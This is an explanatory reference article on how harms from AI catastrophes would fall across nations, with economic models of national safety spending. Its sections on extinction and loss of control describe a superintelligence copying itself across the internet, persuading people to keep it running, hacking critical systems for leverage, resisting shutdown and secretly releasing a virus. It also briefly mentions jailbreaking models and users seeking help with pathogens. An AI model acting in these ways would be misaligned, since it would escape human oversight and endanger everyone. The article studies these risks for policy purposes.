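# AI catastrophes whose harms fall unequally across nations

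## What it means for a nation to share a catastrophe

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause disasters that reach every country, but only a few countries build it. The United States and China train nearly all of the most capable systems. Some of the disasters that researchers worry about would hurt the builders as badly as anyone. An AI that killed all of humanity, for example, would kill Americans and Chinese too. Other disasters would leave the builders unharmed. If criminals used an American model to shut down hospitals in Brazil, hospitals in Ohio would stay open. A government has a stronger selfish reason for caution when it expects to suffer along with everyone else, so the rest of the world can rely more on the builders' self-interest if the builders share more of the total danger.

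### Who builds frontier AI

A developer nation is a state whose companies or government build the most advanced, or frontier, AI. Training and running this AI takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, so the location of computing power, or compute, gives a fair idea of which countries can take part. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws partly on customs records, reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself, with the remaining 18% spread across all other countries. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports from the same data that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. Ownership is even more concentrated, with five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) holding 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

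Counts of models look less lopsided. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Curators judge which models are notable, and many of those they include are below the frontier. Every model that led Epoch AI's capability index between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* reports that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead in scores in March 2026. A small lead in scores is compatible with a lag of several months. By either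 measure, China is close enough that a catastrophe could begin with Chinese or American AI.

People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). The countries that mostly use AI rather than build it include the middle powers, which have real economic or diplomatic weight but no frontier AI programme. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, lists the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as middle powers. Vashistha, in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026), objects that the rest of the world has little say in how the United States and China build, test and govern AI.

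### Four outcomes

This reference sorts the ways AI could harm those other countries into four outcomes, according to how widely the harm spreads and whether the AI did what its owners wanted.

The widest shared catastrophe is human extinction or permanent loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against human wishes in a way that people can no longer correct. The main worry is superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, because people might be unable to outwit such a system if it resisted them. Segal thinks superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving predictably as they grow, and adds that some researchers doubt they will. Permanent loss of control might kill no one at first, but every nation would lose the power to decide its future, including the nation whose company trained the system. Extinction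 is the clearest case of a shared outcome because it harms the developer nation's people as much per head as everyone else.

A regional catastrophe kills or ruins people on a vast scale in some parts of the world while other parts go on functioning. An engineered disease, a war, or a famine after trade collapsed might cause one. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that AI systems could already reinvent dangerous chemicals and solve foundational problems in synthetic biology, and that malicious actors could turn such abilities into weapons for use anywhere. Whether the developer nation suffers depends on where the disaster strikes and on each country's hospitals, food stocks and distance from it.

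Misuse and accidents abroad are smaller events, in which someone turns a developer nation's AI against people in another country or the AI fails at a job it was doing there. Ho and colleagues describe AI that scans code for weaknesses and writes malware able to threaten critical infrastructure. They also expect that as systems improve, people will have stronger reasons to use them where an accident could have serious consequences around the world. The same model may also do the same damage at home, in which case only part of the harm falls on foreigners.

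An aligned AI could leave other nations subordinate to the one that controls it, even if nothing malfunctions, no criminal is involved and nobody dies. Aligned here means that the AI reliably does what those who control it intend, whether or not that is good for others, so a system that faithfully carries out its owner's plan to dominate a neighbour counts as aligned. Many people instead use the word for AI that serves humanity as a whole. Suppose a developer nation had an aligned superintelligence and gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate every other actor. Other nations would then be subordinate because they could not resist or refuse the developer nation's decisions about their affairs, even if it never used that power.

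Milder dependence is easier to picture from the situation in 2026. Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States and China can already make other states depend on them without alliances or coercion, because those states want advanced AI. 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026) carries the essay in Chinese. Segal notes that the large AI companies could cut a weaker state off from data, compute or models in a dispute over, say, taxation. Segal adds that the middle powers may never catch up if AI begins to speed up its own development. This dependence falls well short of subordination because a state can still refuse the terms and go without the technology, but refusing becomes harder as its economy and army come to rely on it.

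One outcome can lead to another. A bid for dominance might start a war, and the war might end in a loss of control as each side hands more decisions to machines. To avoid counting the same deaths twice, the calculations below include each harm only under the final outcome.

### Externalities and safety as a public good

Economists call a harm an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the dealings that produced it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a brake fault in a car. The fault can injure the driver, who bought the car and will take that into account next time. It can also injure a pedestrian who never dealt with the manufacturer, and that injury is a negative externality. The paper predicts that companies will spend too little on preventing such injuries because they do not bear the full cost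 of the harm to society.

In this reference, external harm is harm from a nation's AI development that falls on people outside that nation. This includes harm to Americans from Chinese AI and harm to the Chinese from American AI. Harm can be external to a company but internal to its country. If an American carmaker's car injures a pedestrian in Detroit, the harm is external to the carmaker but internal to the United States, where courts can award damages and Congress can pass safety laws. An injury to a pedestrian in Lagos is external to both. Ho and colleagues say that advanced AI may create "negative global externalities" because AI products and the effects of misuse and accidents cross borders, so a state may regulate its own companies and still face the consequences of what others develop. Within a country, liability law and regulation make companies bear some of the cost of the injuries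 they cause, but nothing of comparable strength does this between countries.

Mistakes and externalities both lead to recklessness, but for different reasons. A government that underrates the danger of extinction will take too much risk and endanger its own citizens along with everyone else, so better evidence could change its mind out of self-interest alone. A government that correctly judges a danger to lie mostly abroad has made no such mistake, and more evidence may only reinforce its decision to take the risk.

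Safety from a catastrophe that all nations would share is a public good. A good is public if one person's use leaves no less of it for others (non-rival) and nobody can keep others from enjoying it (non-excludable). A stable climate and the eradication of a disease are examples. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, examines how far the safety of advanced AI also qualifies. Safety from loss of control plainly does. If engineers in California prevent a loss of control, Peru is safe as well, and Peru's safety takes nothing from anyone else's. But public goods are prone to free-riding. Each country can enjoy the safety that others fund, so each spends less than it would if it stood alone, and total spending is too low.

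One exception applies directly to developer nations. Blomquist and colleagues take from the economist Mancur Olson the idea of a privileged group, actors with enough resources and enough at stake to provide a public good for their own sake, whatever anyone else contributes. The United States and China fit this description well in the case of extinction, because they control the relevant companies and would lose everything. Free-riding by Peru would hardly matter, because Peru has no frontier laboratory to make safe. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that great powers deciding separately may still drive each other into a race, which would undo some of the good. Askell and colleagues, writing about companies, list five conditions that make cooperation easier: trust, large shared gains, little exposure if the other side cheats, little to gain from cheating, and a large shared loss from mutual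 recklessness. When a catastrophe would spare one side, the two sides have much less of a common interest in preventing it.

The idea of a public good fits the other outcomes less well. Protection against a regional catastrophe is partly excludable, since a country can stockpile vaccines for its own people or close its ports. Protection against software attacks is too, since a developer nation can repair its own networks first. The idea does not fit subordination at all. Research that makes AI follow its owners' intentions protects everybody from loss of control, but it also helps the owners dominate other nations, because they could hardly do so with a superintelligence they could not keep aligned.

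### The external share and the unshared portion

The two measures below describe how much of the danger a developer nation shares. They and all the worked figures are this report's own illustrations.

Call the four outcomes k = 1 to 4. Outcome k has a probability p_k and does an amount of harm H_k to the world as a whole. The developer nation bears a fraction h_k of that harm, its harm share for the outcome. Probability times harm gives expected harm, and the developer's share of all expected harm is

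h = Σ p_k H_k h_k / Σ p_k H_k

where Σ means adding up over the four outcomes. The rest, 1 − h, is the external share. H can stand for deaths or for any other unit, provided the unit is the same throughout. Subordination makes the choice awkward, because it may do great harm and kill no one.

The external share, the fraction of a catastrophe's harm that falls on other nations, is a poor guide to whether a nation has reason to be careful. For a shared outcome such as human extinction, it depends only on the country's share of the world's population. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people, so if American AI caused human extinction, the external share would be about 96%. If Chinese AI caused it, the external share would be 83%, because China has roughly 17% of the world's people. For a British laboratory, the figure would exceed 99%. Yet each country would lose everything it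 had to lose, and the British have no less to fear from extinction than the Chinese do.

A better comparison sets the harm a nation bears against the harm it would bear if the damage fell evenly on everyone alive. With n for the developer nation's share of world population, the unshared portion is

1 − h/n

The fraction h/n is the harm per person in the developer nation divided by the harm per person in the world. In an extinction, h equals n, so the unshared portion is zero whatever the country's size. If all the harm falls abroad, h is zero and the unshared portion is 100%. The unshared portion is negative when the developer nation suffers more harm per person than the world average, as it would if an accident struck the laboratory's city. For a nation with 4.2% of the world's people, the two measures compare as follows.

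| Where the harm falls | Harm share | External share | Unshared portion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely abroad | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Half the world average per head in the developer nation | 2.1% | 97.9% | 50% |
| Evenly on everyone, as in extinction | 4.2% | 95.8% | 0% |
| Twice the world average per head in the developer nation | 8.4% | 91.6% | −100% |

The external share is nearly the same in all four cases, so it doesn't show that the developer nation is unharmed in the first and among the main victims in the last.

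When several outcomes are possible, the unshared portion is the average of their separate unshared portions, weighted by expected harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American AI carries a 1% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills 5% of humanity, all of them abroad. The expected loss is 1% of humanity from extinction and 0.5% from the regional catastrophe, so extinction makes up two-thirds of the total even though it is a tenth as likely. Americans would bear 4.2% of the harm from extinction and none from the regional catastrophe, so their share of the total is two-thirds of 4.2%, or 2.8%. The external share is therefore 97.2%, close to the 95.8% for extinction alone. The unshared portion is one-third, because the regional catastrophe, which spares Americans, accounts for one-third of the expected harm.

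The result depends heavily on which harms are counted and how they are weighed. Including the people who would never be born after an extinction gives extinction a far larger H and shrinks the unshared portion towards zero. The unshared portion grows if subordination is considered nearly as bad as death.

### Benefits and the tolerance for risk

Nations build AI because they expect to gain from it, so how the gains are divided matters as well as how the harms are. A nation that takes most of the gains may accept a risk that the world as a whole should refuse, even if that nation fully shares the risk.

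Suppose developing an AI system is worth B to the world and carries a probability p of a harm H. A planner who cared equally about everyone would go ahead as long as the expected harm pH stayed below B, and so would accept any probability up to B/H. Suppose also that the developer nation receives a share b of the benefits and bears a share h of the harm. If it cares only about its own people, it will go ahead as long as p × hH stays below bB. It will therefore accept any probability up to (b/h) × (B/H), which is b/h times the planner's limit.

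If extinction is the only harm, h = n. If the benefits are spread evenly over the world's people, b = n too, and the ratio is 1. A wholly selfish nation would then accept the same maximum risk as the impartial planner, despite an external share of 96%, because foreigners would also receive 96% of the benefits.

A developer nation that takes more than its share of the gains would accept more risk than the planner would. Suppose the United States, with 4.2% of the world's people, receives 25% of the benefits, which is close to its share of world economic output. The ratio is then 25/4.2, or about 6, so where the planner would accept at most a 1% chance of extinction, the United States would accept nearly 6%. With the same 25% of the benefits, China's ratio would be only about 1.5 because its population is much larger. Harm that the developer nation escapes raises the ratio further. In the invented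 example above, where a third of the expected harm was unshared, a ratio of 1 becomes 1.5 and a ratio of 6 becomes about 9.

The true size of b is uncertain. The 25% is an assumption, somewhere between an even spread and the 72% of compute located in the United States. Askell and colleagues list the usual advantages of being first, such as patents and secrets, early access to scarce talent and hardware, and customers who find it hard to switch. They also cite work arguing that late entrants often do better, partly by free-riding on the leader's research. Revenue so far favours the United States. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. But revenue measures what users pay, and a user in Jakarta may gain far more than the price of the subscription. Chinese developers also spread the benefits abroad by releasing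 open-source models, dozens of them by the summer of 2026, according to DW. However, Ho and colleagues observe that many of the societies with most to gain lack the infrastructure and training to use AI.

The same ratio shows when the external share does matter. Suppose American companies and taxpayers pay the full $1 billion cost of a safety test. The planner would buy the test if it prevented more than $1 billion of expected harm worldwide. A United States that counted only its own 4.2% of the harm would buy it only if it prevented more than about $24 billion. Because the country bears the whole cost, b is 100% and the ratio is 1/h. This is the ordinary under-supply of a public good, and it applies to extinction too. Delaying the release of a new model, by contrast, deprives users abroad as well as at home of its benefits. If those benefits would have spread evenly, the selfish nation has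 the right incentive to wait. The stakes in an extinction may be so large that many safety measures are worth buying even after the twenty-fourfold discount, which is a numerical version of the privileged-group argument.

These calculations assume that benefits and harms are linear, so twice the wealth is twice as good and a 2% risk is twice as bad as a 1% risk. Treating benefits as linear probably overstates the gap. If extra money matters less to people who already have plenty, an American who gets six times the average benefit gains less than six times as much in well-being, so the true ratio in the 25% case is likely below 6. The calculations also assume that a nation cares nothing for foreigners. Askell and colleagues similarly assume that companies want only profit, which they say they do not find plausible but adopt as a kind of worst case. The assumption about nations serves the same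 purpose here, since any concern that Americans or Chinese have for people elsewhere would bring their tolerance for risk closer to the planner's.

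## Extinction and permanent loss of control

A superintelligence that humans could no longer correct would be much harder to keep out of a country than an army, a ship or an infected passenger. Those take time to arrive, and a government can try to stop them at the border, but software can run wherever there are suitable computers, including in countries that have never trained a model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how such a system could spread copies of itself through the internet as a computer virus does, persuade people to leave it switched on, or hack into critical systems to gain bargaining power. The paper also quotes the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that such a system could send its source code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world.

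Rendall and colleagues worry less about an AI that sets out to harm people than about one whose goals harm them as a by-product, for instance because it uses up resources that humans need. If it took over power stations and farmland, people would starve whether or not their country had built it. The AI would need some reason to spare the country that built it, and it's hard to see why an AI that ignored its makers' other wishes would respect their wish to be spared.

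The developer nation may even be in danger first. The system would start out on the developer's computers, and the people best able to switch it off would be the company's staff and the government with authority over them. An AI trying to avoid a shutdown would therefore have to deal with the US or Chinese government before it had any reason to act against Peru's. Rendall and colleagues describe a standoff in which humans fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, the AI expects humans to shut it down, and both have a reason to strike first. They also expect states seeking influence abroad to commission the most powerful systems. A state that buys AI for that purpose will probably connect it to its weapons, intelligence services and military communications, so the AI would not need to hack into them.

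The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that AI systems at the time could not cause a loss of control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously, in ways that resemble the behavior people fear from rogue systems.

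### Jones's model of spending against extinction

If extinction would kill a nation's own citizens, the nation can work out what avoiding it is worth in the same way that it prices safer roads. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, does this with a simple economic model. One representative person stands for the whole population. The person has an income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. After a period of about ten years humanity either dies out or survives, and the probability of extinction, δ(x), is lower the more people have spent. The person chooses x to maximise

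u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) β V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption today, V is the satisfaction from the rest of the person's life if humanity survives, and β discounts it because it comes later. The best level of spending satisfies the first-order condition

u′(c) = −δ′(x) β V

The left side is the satisfaction lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the reduction in extinction risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the discounted value of the life at stake. If the right side is larger, the person should spend more on reducing the risk.

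Jones then rearranges the condition so that it gives the fraction of income, s, to spend on safety:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × βV / (u′(c) c)

The first term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second, δ, is the risk that remains to be reduced. The last is the value of the person's remaining life, in years of current consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so this term is around 180 years.

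For a low-end estimate, Jones sets η at 0.01 and the risk at 1% over two decades:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

This puts safety spending, s, at about 1.8% of GDP, or more than $500 billion a year for the United States. The assumed effect of spending is tiny. With η at 0.01, a 1% increase in the safety budget would lower a 1% risk of extinction to 0.9999%. Spending is still worthwhile because lives are so valuable compared with what people consume in a year. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than American GDP per person, about $85,000.

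Jones's fuller version gives much larger numbers. In its baseline, the risk is 1%, safety spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. If the starting risk is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%.

Nobody has measured how well safety spending works, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. But in 33% of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Jones chose the ranges for these values, so the 33% isn't the probability that safety spending is useless. The zero results do show that a nation can fully share a danger and still have no reason to spend money on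 reducing it, if the spending would be ineffective.

### When one nation pays for everyone

Jones counts only people now alive, and in effect only Americans. The value of life and the consumption figure are American, and slides from August 2025 equate a third of 1% of GDP with $100 billion, which is true only of US GDP. So the 15.8% is already what America should spend if it paid alone and the rest of the world were protected for free. Most of the people saved would be foreign, but that doesn't lower the figure.

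A national budget for reducing extinction risk would be larger if it counted foreign lives, by an amount that depends on how those lives are valued. If every life is worth $10 million, the benefit of the same reduction in risk is about 24 times as large for the world as for the United States. If each country instead values its citizens' lives at 180 times their annual consumption, the benefit is only about four times as large, because the United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output. The second method is closer to how governments behave, but it values one American life as much as many Ethiopian lives. Anyone who objects to that has reason to think the national budget falls much further short of the right one than the second method implies.

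Jones's equation can be applied to countries of different sizes, though Jones does not do this. Suppose it took a year of world GDP, rather than American GDP, to reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The United States acting alone should then spend about 1.5% of its GDP instead of 15.8%, because each American dollar would achieve only a quarter as much.

Small countries have even less reason to pay. With Jones's original baseline, a country whose economy is less than about 24% the size of America's should spend nothing, even if nobody else spends anything. Its people face the same 1% risk of death as Americans, but its whole budget would hardly change that risk. China is the only other country above this threshold. This supports the idea that the two developer nations form a privileged group, though the threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If the risk were 10%, the threshold would fall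 to 2.4%, and about twenty other countries would qualify.

Free-riding appears in the model too. If other countries already spent the equivalent of 5% of American GDP, equally effectively, the best American contribution would fall from 15.8% of GDP to about 12.1%. Nearly three-quarters of the foreign money would replace American money.

### Shulman and Thornley's domestic case

Jones's result depends on a general model of what spending could achieve. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley start from a list of policies and ask whether the American lives saved would alone justify the cost. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use published estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI to calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next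 decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley's policies include vaccine prototypes, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control measures and research on AI safety. They put the cost at less than $400 billion over ten years and assume the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people in the world, so in a population of 330 million Americans the package would save about 181,500 lives on average. At the Department of Transportation's lowest value for a life, $7 million, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume the government pays all the costs at once and gets the benefits only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost.

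Americans already alive would gain about 80% of the years of life saved. Those years alone are worth $517 billion, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even without counting benefits to foreigners or future generations. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic than 0.1, which would make the case much stronger.

The weak point is the 0.1. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and judging that the policies would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. The claim is modest, but it is still a judgement. Also, of the roughly $320 billion in costs that they itemise, about $300 billion is for pandemics and only up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, so the calculation doesn't show that spending $400 billion on AI safety would be worthwhile.

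The same method can test whether spending on AI safety is worthwhile. Extinction would kill every American, rather than five in nine, so a given reduction in its probability is worth nearly twice as much. The American lives saved would alone justify spending $10 billion on AI safety if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. Anyone who thinks the danger is real would find it hard to deny that competent research could do that much.

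International cooperation makes more policies worth funding. Shulman and Thornley consider a policy that would cost $1 trillion and reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It would not be worthwhile for the United States alone, which would gain $646 billion by their cautious estimate, but it would be for a group of countries that shared the cost.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately argue for less than a longtermist would ask for. Longtermists are especially concerned with humanity's far future, and many think it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. A government that fully accepted this would spend almost any amount for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. It might build isolated underground colonies, or pay researchers large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies. Shulman and Thornley say voters would never accept the taxes needed to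 fund such measures.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that the extra spending would achieve little, because the best policies already pass the ordinary test and the remaining ones overlap with them. Suppose safer laboratory research would halve a 1% risk from engineered diseases, and so would a monitoring network. The first one adopted would remove half a percentage point of risk, but the second would remove only a quarter of a point. Steeply falling returns are therefore plausible, though they have no measurements of how steeply returns fall.

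Refuges, in which a few people could survive and rebuild civilisation, are the main exception. They would save almost none of the people now alive, so they fail a test that counts only those people. Shulman and Thornley would let governments fund refuges to the extent that citizens want to help future people. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year.

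### Uneven survival

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that an AI takeover would kill a large fraction of people but probably not everyone, and a commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks even billions of deaths are closer to 50% likely than 99%. RAND scientist Michael Vermeer argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that wiping out humanity would not be easy. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI in permanent control could order some people to kill others, or come back to kill the survivors at any time in the next billion years. This reply is convincing if the AI wants everyone dead. But if people die only because the AI is using their resources, some might survive in places it has no use for.

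Several kinds of refuge already exist, but they may offer little protection from runaway AI. *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) places runaway AI among the "overkill" scenarios, in which a powerful hostile force would have little trouble destroying any survivors. The paper reports government bunkers in at least nine countries, including the United States, Russia and Britain, and enough shelter space in Switzerland for its entire population, with food for four and a half months. The United States had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014, each typically carrying more than 100 people and able to stay underwater for over 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples also live without modern technology.

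Turchin and Green are slightly more optimistic about islands in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*. They suggest that a hostile AI might decide that hunting down small, remote groups that posed no threat would take too many resources, although it could later change its mind. They also consider a simpler disaster, in which a computer virus or a wrong command makes an army of military drones attack people indiscriminately. Islanders without robots could wait until the drones ran out of fuel or ammunition, but waiting would work much less well against a superintelligence that could build more drones.

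Research on which countries would survive best mostly concerns disasters other than AI. Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*, reviewed 152 documents on nuclear winter, volcanic eruptions, loss of electricity, pandemics and similar events. They found that Australia was the most resilient country and New Zealand was among the leaders, but that nowhere was safe from everything. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* scores island nations as refuges from a catastrophic pandemic and also puts Australia first, at 0.71 out of 1, ahead of New Zealand at 0.64 and Iceland at 0.58. Distance and home-grown food would help if an AI killed people by releasing a disease or wrecking trade, but would help far less if it were looking for survivors.

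Refuges barely affect how equally nations share the harm. If 100,000 Americans survived in bunkers and submarines while everyone else died, the American unshared portion would be about 0.03%. If instead Australia and New Zealand survived intact and everyone else died, it would be about −0.4%, because Americans would do slightly worse than the world average. But the survivors would matter enormously for humanity's future. Beckstead cites an argument by the economist Robin Hanson that a refuge housing as few as 100 people would significantly improve humanity's odds of surviving a range of disasters.

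A takeover that killed only half of humanity could affect nations much less evenly than extinction would. If it killed a quarter of Americans, their death rate would be half the world's, and the unshared portion would be 50%. If it killed three-quarters of them, their death rate would be one and a half times the world's, and the unshared portion would be −50%. Either seems possible. An AI might attack the United States first because Americans could switch it off, or it might keep Americans alive because they run its data centres and power stations. Once machines could do most of the maintenance work without people, the AI would no longer have that reason to keep Americans alive.

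### Disempowerment and future generations

Humanity could also survive but permanently lose control. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state with superintelligence might put itself at the top of an international hierarchy, and that an AI that escaped human control might take that place instead. The nation that developed the AI might then have the most to lose if it were, for example, the United States, which has far more say in world affairs than Uruguay. It might lose less if the AI were only partly misaligned and kept some of its makers' language, laws or preferences. No evidence settles which outcome is more likely, so the usual assumption that all nations would fully share the harm is less secure for disempowerment than for extinction.

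Jones's estimates and those of Shulman and Thornley put a dollar value on deaths, so they apply to disempowerment only if someone decides how bad it is compared with death. If disempowerment were half as bad, Jones's baseline would give 8.3% of GDP instead of 15.8%, because halving the loss has the same effect as valuing a life at $5 million.

Giving weight to future generations raises the best level of spending. Jones adds a future population the same size as today's and values each of those lives at twice the remaining life of an average American, who is about 40. This triples the stakes and raises the best level from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The proportion rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about the long term, and to 77% when the researchers asked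 people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

Counting future people can also change how equally nations share the loss, if each nation cares only about its own descendants. For example, if China's share of all future people were half its share of people alive now, it would bear half as much of the loss to future generations as its present population suggests. A nation that cared about future people everywhere would not have this reason to discount the loss.

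### Why governments neglect a danger they share

Actual spending is far below any of these figures. Based on an estimate for 2020, Shulman and Thornley say the world spends less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. The total has probably grown since then, but Jones thinks the United States alone could easily justify spending $100 billion a year.

Indifference towards foreigners can't explain the gap, because the benefit to Americans alone would justify the money. Americans are also sometimes willing to pay for safety. Jones notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. But people could see the deaths from Covid, and they protected themselves by staying at home. Extinction would come without earlier deaths for people to see, and one person's sacrifice does almost nothing to prevent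 it.

Shulman and Thornley give a similar explanation. People find it hard to grasp how likely or how large a global catastrophe could be. Nearly everyone would benefit from a safer world, but anyone who works toward it bears much of the burden and receives only a tiny part of the benefit. Politicians have little to gain from a policy whose purpose most voters don't understand. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that early success in controlling AI could make them complacent, as decades without a nuclear war have done.

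Companies have even weaker incentives to prevent extinction. A laboratory's owners and staff would die too, but they are only a few thousand of 340 million Americans. Jones calls the labs' externalities "huge" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. Competition makes matters worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms can end up racing to build AGI even when they expect that reaching it will leave them worse off. The average level of caution among developers may also matter little. Shulman and Thornley point out that, other things being equal, the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to release a dangerous system.

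A government might also understand the risk and accept it. Jones's slides describe an earlier thought experiment in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. Someone who gains the same satisfaction from each doubling of income would accept up to a 33% chance of extinction. For people who gain less from extra wealth, the limit is 2% or lower. But if the AI also halved death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, even they would accept about 25%, since they would otherwise face a high chance of dying from something else. If an American government accepted that risk, a family in Malawi would face the same 25% chance of death, whether or not the cures reached Malawi.

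## Regional catastrophes and unequal survival

A regional catastrophe could kill millions or even billions of people. AI could lead to one mainly through an engineered pandemic, a war that AI-run military systems start or widen, or a long failure of power, payments or food supply. A country's losses would depend on its location, hospitals and food stocks, how much it imported, how well its government worked and how quickly it could repair the damage.

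*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts, who rated 24 risks in late 2025. The survey counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina would qualify on cost alone, so the experts were not necessarily predicting mass death. For 18 of the risks, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% if business went on as usual. With practical safeguards, only five risks stayed above 10%, including dangerous AI capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks.

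### An engineered pandemic

This route starts with a person or group that wants to cause an epidemic but lacks the skill. AI could provide some of it by explaining the science and helping to solve laboratory problems. If they made and released a dangerous pathogen, the disease would still have to spread faster than health workers could find and isolate the sick. An epidemic that did so would continue without further help from AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts engineered pathogens, which copy themselves and can spread worldwide, with conventional weapons, whose effects stay local.

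There is some evidence for the first step. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students with no background in biology spent an hour with chatbots and obtained a list of potential pandemic pathogens and information on how to produce them. The students had already heard experts discuss the subject, however, and finding information is much easier than laboratory work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a warning from international experts that frontier AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases of users who hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Scientists have also recently used AI to produce new viruses, and Guerra (2026), in *Newly created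 viruses are a warning*, sees this as a reason to build several layers of defence before the technology improves further.

Two groups have tried to estimate the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 successful general forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts' estimates therefore imply that the higher figure already applies, unless safeguards have improved. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers only attackers acting alone. It concludes that AI might raise the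 yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean an average of 12,000 extra deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the added probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, far fewer than Covid-19 caused.

In a worse case, an AI would carry out the attack itself. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) quotes a scenario in which an AI secretly prepares a lethal virus and releases it, and societies then need months or years to develop and distribute a vaccine. The paper's cost estimate of $100 trillion to $140 trillion, roughly a year of world output, is based on a death rate like that of the Black Death, which killed between 30% and 60% of Europeans.

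Safeguards could remove most of the added risk, but most countries do not control them. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They lowered their estimate to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from tricking models into ignoring their rules and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Kenya, for example, can improve its hospitals but cannot make an American company secure its model.

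### Unequal deaths in 1918 and Covid-19

AI has never caused a pandemic, so the best evidence on who would die in one comes from past pandemics. The comparison is imperfect because an attacker could choose a deadlier pathogen and release it in several rich cities at once.

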